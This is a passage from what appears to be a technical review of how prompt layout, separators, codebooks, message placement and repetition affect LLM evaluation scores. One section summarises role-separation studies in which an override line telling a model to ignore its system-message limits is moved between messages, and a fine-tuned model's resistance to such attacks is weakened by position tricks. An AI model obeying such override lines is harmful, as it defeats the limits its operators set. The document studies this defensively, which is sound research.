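Su and colleagues changed much less of the prompt, only the character between worked examples, and found larger effects. The gap between the best and worst of their 30 separators varied widely between benchmarks, as this table shows in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
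| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |

A larger model can vary more than a smaller one, as the 70-billion-parameter Llama did compared with the 8-billion one on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Some of the gaps come from a single character. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79.0% and 81.4% with 29 of the separators, but 65.0% with the question mark. On ARC-Challenge, one separator raised its score instead. Gemma scored between 59.2% and 61.8% with 29 separators and 69.7% with the line break.

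Most prompts separate examples with a line break or a blank line. Replacing that break with an ampersand adds an odd character and also runs one example into the next, so the study is a better test of the boundary explanation than of layout in general.

In one task, which resembles extraction, the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Su and colleagues investigated this with feature ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how much the output changes. They compared the importance of the correct key with the average importance of the others, and the correct key's score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. This is only weak evidence that clear boundaries help the model find the right entry, because a model that finds the right key for any reason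 will depend on it more.

In a second, more direct experiment, Su and colleagues added one line to the prompt naming the character that separated the examples. Averaged over all 30 separators, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 29.9% to 57.8% on CommonsenseQA, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 52.2% to 77.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.7% to 63.9% on MMLU. The other model-benchmark pairs gained between 1 and 5 points. The separators stayed the same, so at least some of the earlier loss came from models failing to identify where examples began and ended.

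The extra line raised average scores more reliably than it reduced the spread. For Llama-3.1-70B on CommonsenseQA, the gap between the best and worst separators shrank from 40.0 to 17.9 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 29.1 to 46.4 points, because most separators gained a lot while the underscore gained only about 4 points. On MMLU, the gap for Llama-3.1-70B barely changed.

Su and colleagues also collected some loose evidence on familiarity. They counted how often five separators appeared in the training data of Olmo 2, another open model, and line breaks made up 67% of the total. Line breaks also worked well for the Llama and Gemma models. But the exclamation mark, which isn't among the five, gave the best MMLU score for three of the four models in the table above. A proper test would count separators in the tested models' own training data, which their developers haven't published.

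The scoring method probably enlarged these effects. The open models were scored by log-likelihood, which also accompanied large swings in Hua and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4o was scored on written answers, and its MMLU scores still varied by 46 points. Su and colleagues replaced the original answer-reading program because it failed on GPT-4o's replies, but they give no parse rate for the new one, so unreadable answers may account for some of that range. Without the separators "?", ":" and "!", GPT-4o's scores stayed between 65.1% and 78.6%. The exclamation mark was its third-worst separator, although it is one of the two that Su and colleagues recommend.

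Small models aren't always this sensitive. After fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data, Llama-3.2-3B scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across all 30 separators. There are no scores for the same model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much the training helped.

### Instructions written for people

A list of exam questions with answers gives a model little information about the task, but many extraction and labelling projects have a codebook, the detailed guide that human annotators follow. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) asked whether layout still matters when the prompt contains a whole codebook. Their study, published in PLOS One in August 2026, used about 703,000 calls to four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, and Alibaba's open models Qwen 3.5 397B and Qwen 3.5 9B.

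The texts are messages that people wrote during economics experiments. There are three tasks:

- promise: decide whether a statement in a game about shared funds is a promise or empty talk (1,494 statements)
- voting: rate the strategic thinking in a message from a voting game, from level 0 to level 3 (493 messages)
- coordination: do the same for messages from coordination games, from level 0 to level 5 (851 messages)

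The levels come from a theory of how many steps ahead players reason about one another. Two people had labelled every item, and Çelebi and Penczynski kept only the items whose two labels matched. This makes the answer key reliable but removes the most ambiguous messages, where layout might have had more influence.

Each task had a minimal prompt and a full one. The minimal prompt had one line on the categories, such as a request for a level of strategic thinking from 0 to 3. The full prompt, 1,000 to 1,500 words long, copied the codebook's definitions, its description of the game and, for the strategic tasks, its account of the theory. Çelebi and Penczynski laid out both prompts in five ways: markdown with headings and bullets, titles with bullets, titles with prose, bullets without headings, and unformatted text. Every version required the answer as a JSON object.

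They compared each of the other four layouts with markdown using the McNemar test. The test ignores every item that the model gets right under both layouts or wrong under both. If b items are right only under the first layout and c items are right only under the second, the basic form of the statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A χ² value above 10.83 corresponds to p < 0.001, the threshold in this study. If the two layouts were equally good, chance would produce a value that large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Suppose a new layout changes the verdict on 60 of the 493 voting messages, 40 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4.1 points, but χ² is (40 − 20)² / 60, or 6.7, so the fall doesn't count as significant.

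Four alternative layouts and three tasks gave 12 comparisons for each model at each level of detail. This table shows how many were significant.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 (2 better than markdown, 1 worse) | 1 (worse) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1 (better) | 1 (better) |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2 (1 better, 1 worse) | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 6 (4 better, 2 worse) | 0 |

With the full codebook, 2 of the 48 comparisons were significant. With the minimal prompt, 12 were, with 8 favouring the other layout and 4 favouring markdown. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce even one significant result, so layout mattered in some cases, but the results for one model and task didn't predict which layout would help on the next.

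Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that larger models are more robust to surface variation. The layout results support this for the Qwen pair but not for the GPT pair, where the larger model had three significant changes on the minimal prompt and the smaller had one.

A non-significant result is also compatible with an effect of a few points. If a tenth of the items change verdict, accuracy has to move by about 5 points on the voting task, or 3 on the promise task, to be significant. That is precise enough to rule out swings of 20 or 30 points under a full codebook, but not to rank two models that are 2 points apart.

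### Content against surface

Adding the codebook changed scores far more than rearranging it. The table gives accuracy first with the minimal prompt, then with the full prompt, which is in markdown and has no worked examples.

| Model | Promise | Voting | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 |
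| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

GPT-5.4 scored 34 points higher on the voting task with the full prompt than with the minimal one. Anyone who had tested it only with the minimal prompt might have concluded that it couldn't recognise strategic reasoning, when it lacked the definition of the levels. The minimal prompt also hid differences between models. With the full prompt, both small models scored more than 10 points below their larger relatives on this task. With the minimal prompt, they scored slightly above them, though the confidence intervals overlap.

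On the promise task, definitions made little difference, probably because models can already recognize a promise without them. But adding the codebook's 21 worked examples to the full prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by another 14 points, to 88.2%. On the voting task, 13 examples alone raised the minimal prompt's score by 37 points, but adding them to the full codebook raised it by only 2.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Examples and definitions seem to carry much of the same information, and a model given one often gains little from the other.

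Longer reasoning didn't make up for the content missing from the minimal prompt. With that prompt, a high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 19.7 points on the coordination task but lowered it by 11.5 on the voting task. Once the full codebook was in the prompt, reasoning made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

Changing a prompt's framing can also change its content. Çelebi and Penczynski also tested two additions that they class as surface framing: a role, such as an economist who is an expert in this kind of reasoning, and a sentence describing the general task. On minimal prompts, half of the 36 framing comparisons were significant, a larger share than for layout. But the task sentence adds information, because it names the game, which the minimal prompt otherwise leaves out. Even with the full codebook, adding this sentence raised GPT-5.4's score by about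 3 points on two tasks, while the role alone had no significant effect on any model.

A prompt about invoices needs less explanation than one about a theory of strategic thinking, because a model will usually recognise a due date without help. It still needs to define what a reader couldn't guess, such as whether "total due" includes an unpaid balance from last month, or whether "supplier" means the company that sells the electricity or the one that owns the cables. The same need appears in Murin's hospital records, where most disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented".

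### Whether stability shows that a prompt is complete

Çelebi and Penczynski suggest testing whether a prompt is well specified, meaning that it contains the information the task requires, by checking whether the labels stay consistent when the evaluator reformats, reframes or rewords it. Their other tests fit this idea. When the prompt had no examples, translating it into Turkish or German and back changed every model's accuracy by less than 1 point. Adding either extra explanation or irrelevant text of the same length to the full codebook didn't significantly change GPT-5.4's results.

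*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) reached a related conclusion with much less detailed prompts. It compared ten prompts that end in a bare cue, such as "Sentiment:", with ten that describe the task and list the labels. On film reviews, LLaMA-3.1-8B's mean accuracy rose from 69.2% with the bare prompts to 85.4% with the fuller ones, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 7.3 points to 4.3. On MMLU, the mean rose from 43.6% to 57.0%, and the standard deviation fell from 14.4 points to 0.6.

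Log-likelihood scoring, which also produced these results, helps explain the difference. Under the bare prompts, the label words often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the scoring program was choosing between words the model was very unlikely to write. Small changes in the prompt could easily reverse their order.

Pecher and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct label from a model's internal activity. In the two newer LLaMA models, the probes did well in the middle layers under both kinds of prompt, but their accuracy fell towards the last layers. This suggests that bare prompts interfere more with how the models produce an answer than with how they process the input. It doesn't prove that the models could have given the right answer, because the probes learned the task from labelled data and the models had none.

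Fuller prompts didn't always help. With them, the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B's mean accuracy on film reviews fell from 82.6% to 77.6%, and the standard deviation rose from 5.1 points to 11.9. On a set of news articles to be sorted by topic, all three base models (those without instruction training) had lower mean accuracy with the fuller prompts. So a prompt can contain the labels and task description and still produce unstable results, at least with a weak model.

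Stable accuracy across layouts is also weaker evidence about a prompt than a change in accuracy. Suppose an evaluator thinks a prompt is equally likely to be thin or complete and tries one new layout. In Çelebi and Penczynski's comparisons, accuracy changed significantly 12 times in 48 with the minimal prompt and 2 times in 48 with the full one. If those rates apply and accuracy changes significantly, the probability that the prompt is thin rises from 50% to 12/14, or 86%. If it doesn't, the probability that the prompt is complete rises only to 46/82, or 56%, because accuracy usually doesn't change significantly with thin prompts either. Trying more layouts would help, but less than the same number of independent tests, since one model accounted for half of the significant changes with the minimal prompt.

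A model can be stable across layouts because it has the right information or because it makes the same mistake every time. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the voting task was below 50% with the minimal prompt, yet only 3 of its 12 layout changes across the three tasks made a significant difference. On the promise task, GPT-5.4 scored 14 points lower with the full codebook than with examples, a gap that could not be seen from the layout results.

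The claim is about consistent labels, but the McNemar test checks whether accuracy changes. If a new layout corrects 30 labels and makes 30 others wrong, χ² is zero even though 60 labels have changed. Counting the changed labels, or using a measure of agreement such as kappa, would show how consistent the labels are.

Çelebi and Penczynski leave practical tests of completeness to future work. They also describe their material as a best case, because players in these games have few things to talk about and the codebooks are unusually precise. Their test is most useful as a warning. If the scores move when an evaluator changes bullets to prose, something is probably missing from the prompt. If they don't move, reading a sample of the errors is still the better way to find missing definitions.

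### The layout of a long document

The layout of the document itself can also vary. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tests this with the Book of Veyra, an imaginary reference work in which 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures each have a unique name and attributes such as a founding year. A program generated all of it from random tables, so no model can have learned the facts in training. Eliav wrote the same facts in markdown, plain text, prose and tables, and cut the book to nominal lengths from 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Each question asks for one fact, such as the name of the star in a particular system, which is close to extracting one field from a very long document.

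Up to 64,000 tokens, all five models answered 98% to 100% of these questions correctly in every layout. Larger differences appeared at 128,000 tokens and above. These are the clearest cases, with accuracy in percent, for two models from Anthropic:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, 128,000 | 81.7 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 | 95.0 | 85.0 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
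| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 | 66.7 | 86.7 | 66.7 | 81.7 |

Plain text was by far the worst layout for Haiku and the best for Sonnet 5 at the greatest length. Google's Gemini Flash varied much less, by 5.0 points at 256,000 tokens and 6.7 at 512,000. (Eliav at one point describes the table as the worst or joint worst layout for Sonnet 5 at 512,000 tokens, but in the reported figures it comes second.)

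Eliav based each percentage on only 20 questions, asked three times each. If all 60 replies were independent, the 95% interval for Haiku would be 27–51% in plain text and 70–89% in markdown. But repeats of a question tend to get the same result, so the real uncertainty is greater. If the three repeats always agreed, the effective sample would be 20 replies, and the intervals would widen to 21–60% and 60–93%. Because even these intervals barely touch, and the questions were the same in each layout, Haiku's much lower score in plain text is probably a real effect. Sonnet 5's 20-point advantage in plain text over markdown is less certain. It amounts to 12 replies, which could come from as few as four questions, and the intervals overlap even if all 60 replies are treated as independent.

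At 512,000 tokens in markdown, about three in four of Sonnet 5's wrong replies were refusals, in which it said it had insufficient information. It gave a wrong fact in only about 5 of 60 replies. Part of plain text's advantage comes from fewer refusals. Refusals may also explain Haiku's low score. On a separate set of questions that each contained a false statement about the book, Haiku declined to answer none at 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Refusals are worth counting separately because they are closer to blank fields than to wrong values.

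Length in tokens doesn't explain the results. At the nominal 128,000 level, the book takes 93,587 tokens in plain text, 114,256 in prose, 117,722 in markdown and 127,961 in tables, according to one standard tokenizer. If length explained the results, plain text should have been the easiest layout for Haiku. At 512,000, the shortest layout did come first for Sonnet 5, but the longest came second.

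Boundaries don't explain the results either. Eliav expected prose to do worst because it has no line breaks within an entry, but it matched the table on Haiku. Sentences may have helped by keeping each value closer to the name it belongs to, whereas plain text puts the value on its own line and doesn't mark where the entry starts. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Eliav also gave models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay, in different layouts. At 80 rules, almost no reply obeyed all of them in any layout. The share of rules obeyed usually differed by less than 2.5 percentage points between markdown and plain text, and for most models neither was consistently better. The exception was an open model, Qwen 35B, which did 4.8 points better in plain text at 160 rules. Moving the rules between the system message and the user message often made a bigger difference than changing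 the layout.

With 40 or 80 rules, every model except Gemini Flash stayed within 2.5 points of its plain-text score when the rules were laid out as prose or a table. Gemini Flash's compliance was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text with 40 rules, and 15.0 points lower in a table with 80. Many of these replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules, so the layout had apparently triggered a fault in the output.

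### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about layout comes from how fully the prompts described the task. Llama-3.1-70B's score on CommonsenseQA varied by 40 points when the model had to infer the separator and by 18 when the prompt named it. When four models were given a codebook, the number of layout changes with a significant effect fell from 12 of 48 to 2 of 48. The missing information differed, but in both cases layout mattered more when the model had to infer something the prompt could have stated.

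Stronger models' scores probably change less with layout, but the evidence is mixed. The largest effects come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and the smallest of the four codebook models was also the least stable. But Llama-3.1-70B was no more stable than its smaller relative, and layout affected GPT-5.4 more often than GPT-5.4-nano. Newer models also differ from older ones in training, and researchers tested them with different tasks and scoring rules. Running the 30 separators on 2026 models, with written answers and a logged parse rate, would help separate these factors.

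Layout can still affect scores on very long documents, even with a full task description and a recent model. The questions about the Book of Veyra were clear, and the same models had answered such questions almost perfectly at 64,000 tokens. Layout mattered only near the length at which each model began to fail. Scores may have been stable at shorter lengths partly because the questions were easy, since no layout can raise a score above 100%. With a schema of hundreds of fields, like the one on which every model Ferguson and Pennington tried failed, layout might affect scores at much shorter lengths.

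For a one-page invoice with five well-defined fields, a current model will probably score within a few points in any of the four layouts, so the evaluator's time is better spent on definitions and examples, with the examples separated by ordinary line breaks. For a 300-page set of accounts, running the same questions at full length in at least two layouts is worthwhile, because results on short extracts wouldn't have predicted Haiku's fall to 38.3%.

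## Placing instructions in the system or the user message

An evaluator also has to choose whether to put the instructions for an extraction task in the system message or the user message. The definitions of the invoice fields can go in the system message, with the invoice alone in the user message, or both can go in the user message. The chat template joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, so the model receives the same words either way, but the role markers around them change, and sometimes the order of the text does too.

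### Separating role from position

Consider three ways to send the same invoice prompt:

- A: the definitions in the system message, the invoice in the user message
- B: the definitions and then the invoice, both in the user message
- C: the invoice and then the definitions, both in the user message

A and B have the same words in the same order and differ only in whether the marker that opens the user message comes before or after the definitions. A difference in their scores comes from the role, provided that B's system message isn't empty. B and C both put the definitions in the user message, but B puts them before the invoice and C puts them after it. In C the definitions are next to the answer, but they come too late to affect how the model processes the invoice. A and C differ in both role and position, so comparing them can't show which mattered.

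An instruction's role can matter even when the order of the text stays the same. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 a system message that limited what it should help with, then added a line telling it to ignore the limits. They put the line either at the end of the system message or at the start of the user message. GPT-3.5 refused the forbidden request 74% of the time when the line was in the system message and 100% of the time when it was in the user message.

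Some developers train models to treat system and user messages differently. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with a method called the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above the output of tools. The ranking determines which message the model should follow when two conflict. Extraction prompts rarely contain a conflict, so the ranking alone gives little reason to expect that putting instructions in the system message will make extracted due dates more accurate.

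A model can also learn to rely on position instead of role. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which it had to treat the user message as data, not instructions. It then resisted a simple attack in the user message every time. When they inserted a few general sentences before the main instruction in the system message, it resisted less than half the time. Inserting empty tokens, or changing only the numbers that encode each token's position, also weakened the main instruction. The model had apparently learned to prioritize text near the start of the sequence. This was a small fine-tuning experiment, and commercial models may have learned something different.

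Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these factors in 14 open models by giving them conflicting instructions and recording which one each reply followed. When both instructions were in one message, the first won between 72% and 95% of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, the first won between 23% and 63%. The system role offered less protection than the instruction hierarchy would suggest. In tasks about choosing a tool or a place to save a file, a policy at the start of the system message won less often than the same text in a labelled user message at the start. The gap was between 6 and 49 points, and it appeared in every model, with reasoning on or off. (For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open models, the comparison used a "developer" message instead of a system message.)

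These results concern conflicting instructions, so they don't show where to put a single clear one. They do apply when the system message asks for dates as YYYY-MM-DD but an old template in the user message still asks for DD/MM/YYYY. The score then depends partly on which instruction the model follows, so the evaluator should remove the conflict before testing placement.

The template also determines what a model receives as its system message. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, point out that DeepSeek's published template for R1, a reasoning model, puts system text at the start of the conversation without a separate marker. Other templates add a default system message when the evaluator sends only a user message. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports prompts for two open models in this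 case. Dream's template adds "You are a helpful assistant." and LLaDA's adds nothing.

### Moving checkable rules between messages

Mu and colleagues tested placement with a version of IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. In one task, the model must write a résumé that has fewer than ten words in capital letters and is enclosed in quotation marks. They used GPT-4o to separate each basic request from its rules, then checked some of the results by hand. In one condition, the rules went in the system message and the request in the user message. In the other, both went in the user message, with the rules first. The order of the text therefore stayed the same, as in A and B above, but the second condition left the system message without instructions.

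The table gives the percentage of replies that obeyed every rule.

| Model | Rules in system message | Rules in user message | Difference (system minus user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 84.3 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 79.4 | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8 | 83.8 | −11.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0 | 86.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.9 | 92.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 77.9 | −11.3 |

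Scores generally dropped when the instructions were in the system message, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.1 8B's system-message score is 62.3% to 70.9%. At that level of precision, GPT-4o mini's 2.4-point difference could be chance, but the 11-point differences probably aren't.

Mu and colleagues suggest that Google may have trained Gemini more heavily on system messages, though Google hasn't published the details. Their fine-tuning results make this plausible. They trained Llama 3 8B on two sets of conversations, one with generic system messages and one with more varied and realistic ones. With the generic set, the model scored 50.9% when the rules were in the system message and 53.4% when they were in the user message. With the realistic set, it scored 59.6% and 56.0%. The realistic set raised the system-message score more, making the system message the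 better placement. Which placement scores higher can therefore depend on how the developer trained the model, and evaluators usually can't find that out.

Eliav's essay experiment also moved rules between messages, with more rules and newer models. The rules always came before the essay task, and the system message was empty when they were in the user message. With 160 rules, moving them from the system message to the user message changed the share of rules obeyed as follows:

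| Model | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini Flash | −8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | no clear change |

Two Anthropic models responded differently from each other, as did two Qwen models, so the developer doesn't predict the effect. The smallest reported change, a 1.8-point fall for Qwen 27B, is also uncertain. Each placement had 80 essays per model, or 12,800 rule checks, and Eliav's confidence intervals seem to treat every check as independent. But one short or missing essay can break many rules at once. Allowing for that would widen the intervals, possibly enough for Qwen 27B's to include zero.

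Placement also affected how many rules Gemini Flash could handle. Eliav fitted a curve to the decline in compliance and estimated that the sharp fall began at about 82 rules in the system message and 46 in the user message. For Claude Haiku, the two estimates were close, at 98 and 104. Some of Gemini Flash's loss may come from the output fault described earlier, which left some replies without an essay.

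Few extraction prompts have 160 rules, but a schema with a hundred fields, each with its own date format or unit, could come close. Placement might matter more for such a schema than for a five-field invoice.

### Guidelines for a research agent

Placement can also affect longer tasks, in which a model searches the web and uses tools over many steps. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reads an agent's log during a task and writes guidelines for the agent, such as trying synonyms when a search fails. The team used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require several tools, to test where to put the guidelines. The split placement put lasting guidelines in the system message and task-specific ones in the user message. The hybrid placement put saved guidelines in the system message and newly written ones in the user message.

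| Placement of guidelines | Accuracy (%) | Errors | Times step limit reached | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 32.73 | 1,714 | 255 | 9,824 |
| System message | 46.06 | 1,461 | 227 | 7,430 |
| User message | 41.21 | 1,000 | 130 | 7,408 |
| Split | 35.76 | 1,204 | 141 | 7,319 |
| Hybrid | 43.64 | 1,109 | 139 | 6,620 |

Pei and colleagues attribute the lower score with guidelines in the user message to "over-compliance". In their account, the agent treats these guidelines as direct orders, follows them too strictly and stops before it has explored enough. They say guidelines in the system message act more like background advice. The lower counts of errors and of runs that reached the step limit fit this explanation.

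Agents took almost as many steps with the guidelines in the user message (7,408) as with them in the system message (7,430), which doesn't fit the explanation that they stopped early. Since fewer runs reached the limit, the other runs must have been longer or more numerous. Fewer errors could also mean that the agents followed good advice. Reading the logs of the tasks that failed only with the user message would test the early-stopping explanation more directly.

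The guidelines also differed between conditions because the system kept rewriting them during the test, with 1,648 updates in the user-message condition and 1,379 in the system-message condition. Agents loaded lasting guidelines 1,990 times in the user-message condition and 2,962 times in the system-message condition. The two conditions therefore differed in the guidelines' message role, position and content. A cleaner experiment would use one fixed set of guidelines and change only which message contains it.

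The 4.85-point gap is also small in absolute terms: the agent solved 76 tasks with the instructions in the system message and 68 with them in the user message. Pei and colleagues don't report how many tasks had different results under the two placements, which is needed to judge whether the gap could be due to chance. In another part of the study, two versions of the agent with different guidelines solved 74 and 76 tasks, and 38 tasks were solved by only one of the two. If 38 tasks also differed here, 23 would have been solved only with the system message and 15 only with the user message. The McNemar statistic would then be (23 − 15)² / 38, or 1.7, below the usual threshold of 3.84 for significance at the 5% level.

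The gap between system and split placement is larger, at 17 tasks. Pei and colleagues attribute the poor split result to conflicting priorities between the two messages and cite its low error count as a sign of excessive caution. But the user and hybrid placements both had fewer errors and higher accuracy than the split placement.

### Following the format and finding the fact

The rules in the IFEval and essay experiments mostly concern the form of a reply, such as its length or the words it may use. An extraction score also depends on whether the model finds the right value. Rouzegar and Makrehchi (2025), in *The Impact of Role Design in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, measured form and correctness separately. They compared putting the whole prompt in the user message with moving the general instruction to the system message and leaving the question in the user message.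 "Format" below is the percentage of replies in exactly the requested form, such as a single letter. Before calculating F1, they used a program to find the answer in replies that were not in that form.

| Model and dataset | Format: user only → system and user | F1: user only → system and user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 24 → 60 | 68 → 68 |
| GPT-3.5, ARC | 73 → 39 | 76 → 80 |
| GPT-4o, CommonsenseQA | 100 → 100 | 77 → 80 |
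| GPT-4o, ARC | 99 → 100 | 96 → 96 |

Moving the instruction between the system and user messages changed GPT-3.5's format compliance by more than 30 points on both datasets, in opposite directions, but changed its F1 by at most 4 points. A strict scoring program would have recorded a large gain on one dataset and a large loss on the other. GPT-4o nearly always followed the format, so placement could barely change its compliance.

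Placement sometimes changed the answers themselves. When the prompt also contained three worked examples, moving the instruction to the system message lowered GPT-3.5's F1 on film reviews from 93 to 67, although every reply was in the right format. The cause is unclear. GPT-4o's score on the same task fell from 96 to 92. All of these models are now old, and the tasks were classification and question answering, so the results are more useful for separating effects on format from effects on content than for predicting how a 2026 model will behave.

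Braun, Lilienbeck and Mentjukov (2025), in *The Hidden Structure*, studied a task much closer to invoice extraction. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 commercial contracts and 928 questions, such as whether a contract restricts competition. The models had to answer yes or no and, if yes, quote the relevant clause. An answer counted only if the yes or no was right and any quotation matched the reference word for word.

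In the first version of the prompt, the system message said only that the model was a helpful assistant, and the user message contained the instructions, question and contract in that order. The second version moved the instructions to the system message and added a line about the document's format, for example that the model would receive structured markdown. The table gives percent accuracy for the first version, then the second.

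| Contract text | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original plain text | 48.6 → 50.1 | 67.8 → 77.5 |
| Text from ordinary optical character recognition | 47.3 → 51.1 | 49.0 → 56.8 |
| Markdown produced by GPT-4o from page images | 47.6 → 52.3 | 66.9 → 80.0 |

With 928 questions, GPT-4o's 1.5-point gain on plain text could easily be chance. GPT-4.1's gains of 8 to 13 points are too large to be chance, but they can't be attributed to placement alone, because the second prompt also included a line describing the type of document. Adding that line to the user-message version as well would have separated the two effects.

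The second prompt may also have improved quoting more than reading, because a model that found the right clause but left out its last few words got no credit. Braun and colleagues also used a judge model to score answers by content, which would help tell the two apart, but left those results for a later paper. Scores for the yes-or-no part alone would also help, since they don't depend on copying the clause exactly.

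No experiment here measures how role alone affects whether a model finds a fact in a document. The closest evidence suggests that placement is more likely to change whether a model writes a due date in the requested form than whether it picks the right date. An evaluator can check this by comparing the strict score with the score by meaning on the saved replies. If only the strict score changes with placement, the model is finding the same facts.

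### Where to put worked examples

Worked examples can also go in either message. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested ten open models, moving an unchanged block of five examples between four positions in the prompt. Two positions were in the system message, before or after the general instructions, and two were in the user message, before or after the question. The text appears in the same order whether the examples end the system message or start the user message, so comparing these two positions tests only the effect of the message role.

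On MMLU, the average accuracy across the ten models was:

| Position of examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 33.6 |
| Start of system message | 68.9 |
| End of system message | 69.5 |
| Start of user message | 68.7 |
| End of user message, after the question | 45.2 |

Placing the examples in any of the three positions before the question gave almost the same average score, with no statistically significant differences. Putting them after the question lowered scores by more than 20 points, so the order of the text mattered far more here than the message role.

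Answer format may account for some of the loss. Random guessing on MMLU gives about 25%, so an average of 33.6% without examples is suspiciously low for a group that includes models with 70 billion parameters or more. The examples probably helped by showing how to write the answer as well as how to choose it. Examples placed after the question may do this less well, because the text just before the reply is then a finished answer to a different question.

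Another task, SQuAD, asks for a phrase from a supplied passage. For Llama 3 3B, examples at the start of the system message improved 41.0% of the answers compared with no examples, and examples after the question improved 26.5%. These two placements differ in both message role and position. Larger models didn't always follow this pattern. Llama 3 70B usually did best with examples at the start of the user message, and on school mathematics problems it did much better with examples after the question than at the start of the system message.

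Many answers can change even when average accuracy changes little. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the start of the user message to the start of the system message changed over 20% of Llama 3 3B's answers and under 10% of Llama 3 70B's. For invoices, the safest starting point is to put the examples before the document. It is worth testing both the system and user message on the model being used.

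### Running a placement test

Eliav recommends testing both placements on each model, because the direction of the effect varied and could not be predicted from the results. The test takes little compute for short documents. The evaluator writes the instructions once and sends them in the system message in one condition and at the start of the user message in the other. The document, worked examples, output limit, sampling settings and scoring rule stay the same. A third condition, with the instructions after the document, would measure the effect of position separately. Putting a copy in both messages would test repetition as well as placement, so it belongs in another experiment.

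If one condition leaves the system message empty, the chat template may insert a default line or omit the message, depending on the model. An evaluator can avoid this difference by putting the same short line in the system message in both conditions and adding the instructions after it in only one.

With an open model, the evaluator can print the complete sequence that the template produces for each placement. The two sequences should differ only in which side of the user marker the instructions are on. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) is a useful example because it kept the text identical, changed only the role around it, and recorded the markers for each model. With a closed model, the evaluator usually can't see the final sequence but can still save the exact messages sent to the provider.

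An evaluator comparing the two placements should use the same documents for both and report parse rate, format compliance and correct values separately. If placement changes the score, the evaluator should check which fields changed before choosing where to put the instructions. The published result should state which message held the instructions and include the full system message, with any default text from the template.

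## Repeating the prompt or its instructions

An evaluator can also put the same text into a prompt more than once. A repeat tells the model nothing new, yet in some tests it has raised a score from about 20% to nearly 100%, and in others it has had no effect. Results depend partly on what the evaluator adds. For the electricity invoice, there are four options:

- the whole prompt: the instructions, the invoice and the question, then all of it again
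- only the question, such as "What is the due date?", two or more times
- only an instruction, such as the date format, once before the invoice and once after it
- filler: text unrelated to the task, such as a row of full stops or the numbers from 1 to 300

In an early case study from *The Prompt Report*, a 2024 survey of prompting techniques, a prompt engineer accidentally pasted an email with project background into the prompt twice. Removing the duplicate lowered F1. One prompt on one dataset can't show why this happened, but later experiments have tested several explanations.

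### What a second copy can use

Suppose a prompt contains a list of 50 names followed by a request for the 25th. Because of causal attention, the request cannot affect how the model processes the names.

If the prompt repeats the list and the question, the second copy of the list comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when it processes the names. For each name in the second copy, the model can also use the names that come later in the list, because they all appear in the first copy. Repetition doesn't change how the model processes the first copy, and the model can use both copies when it answers.

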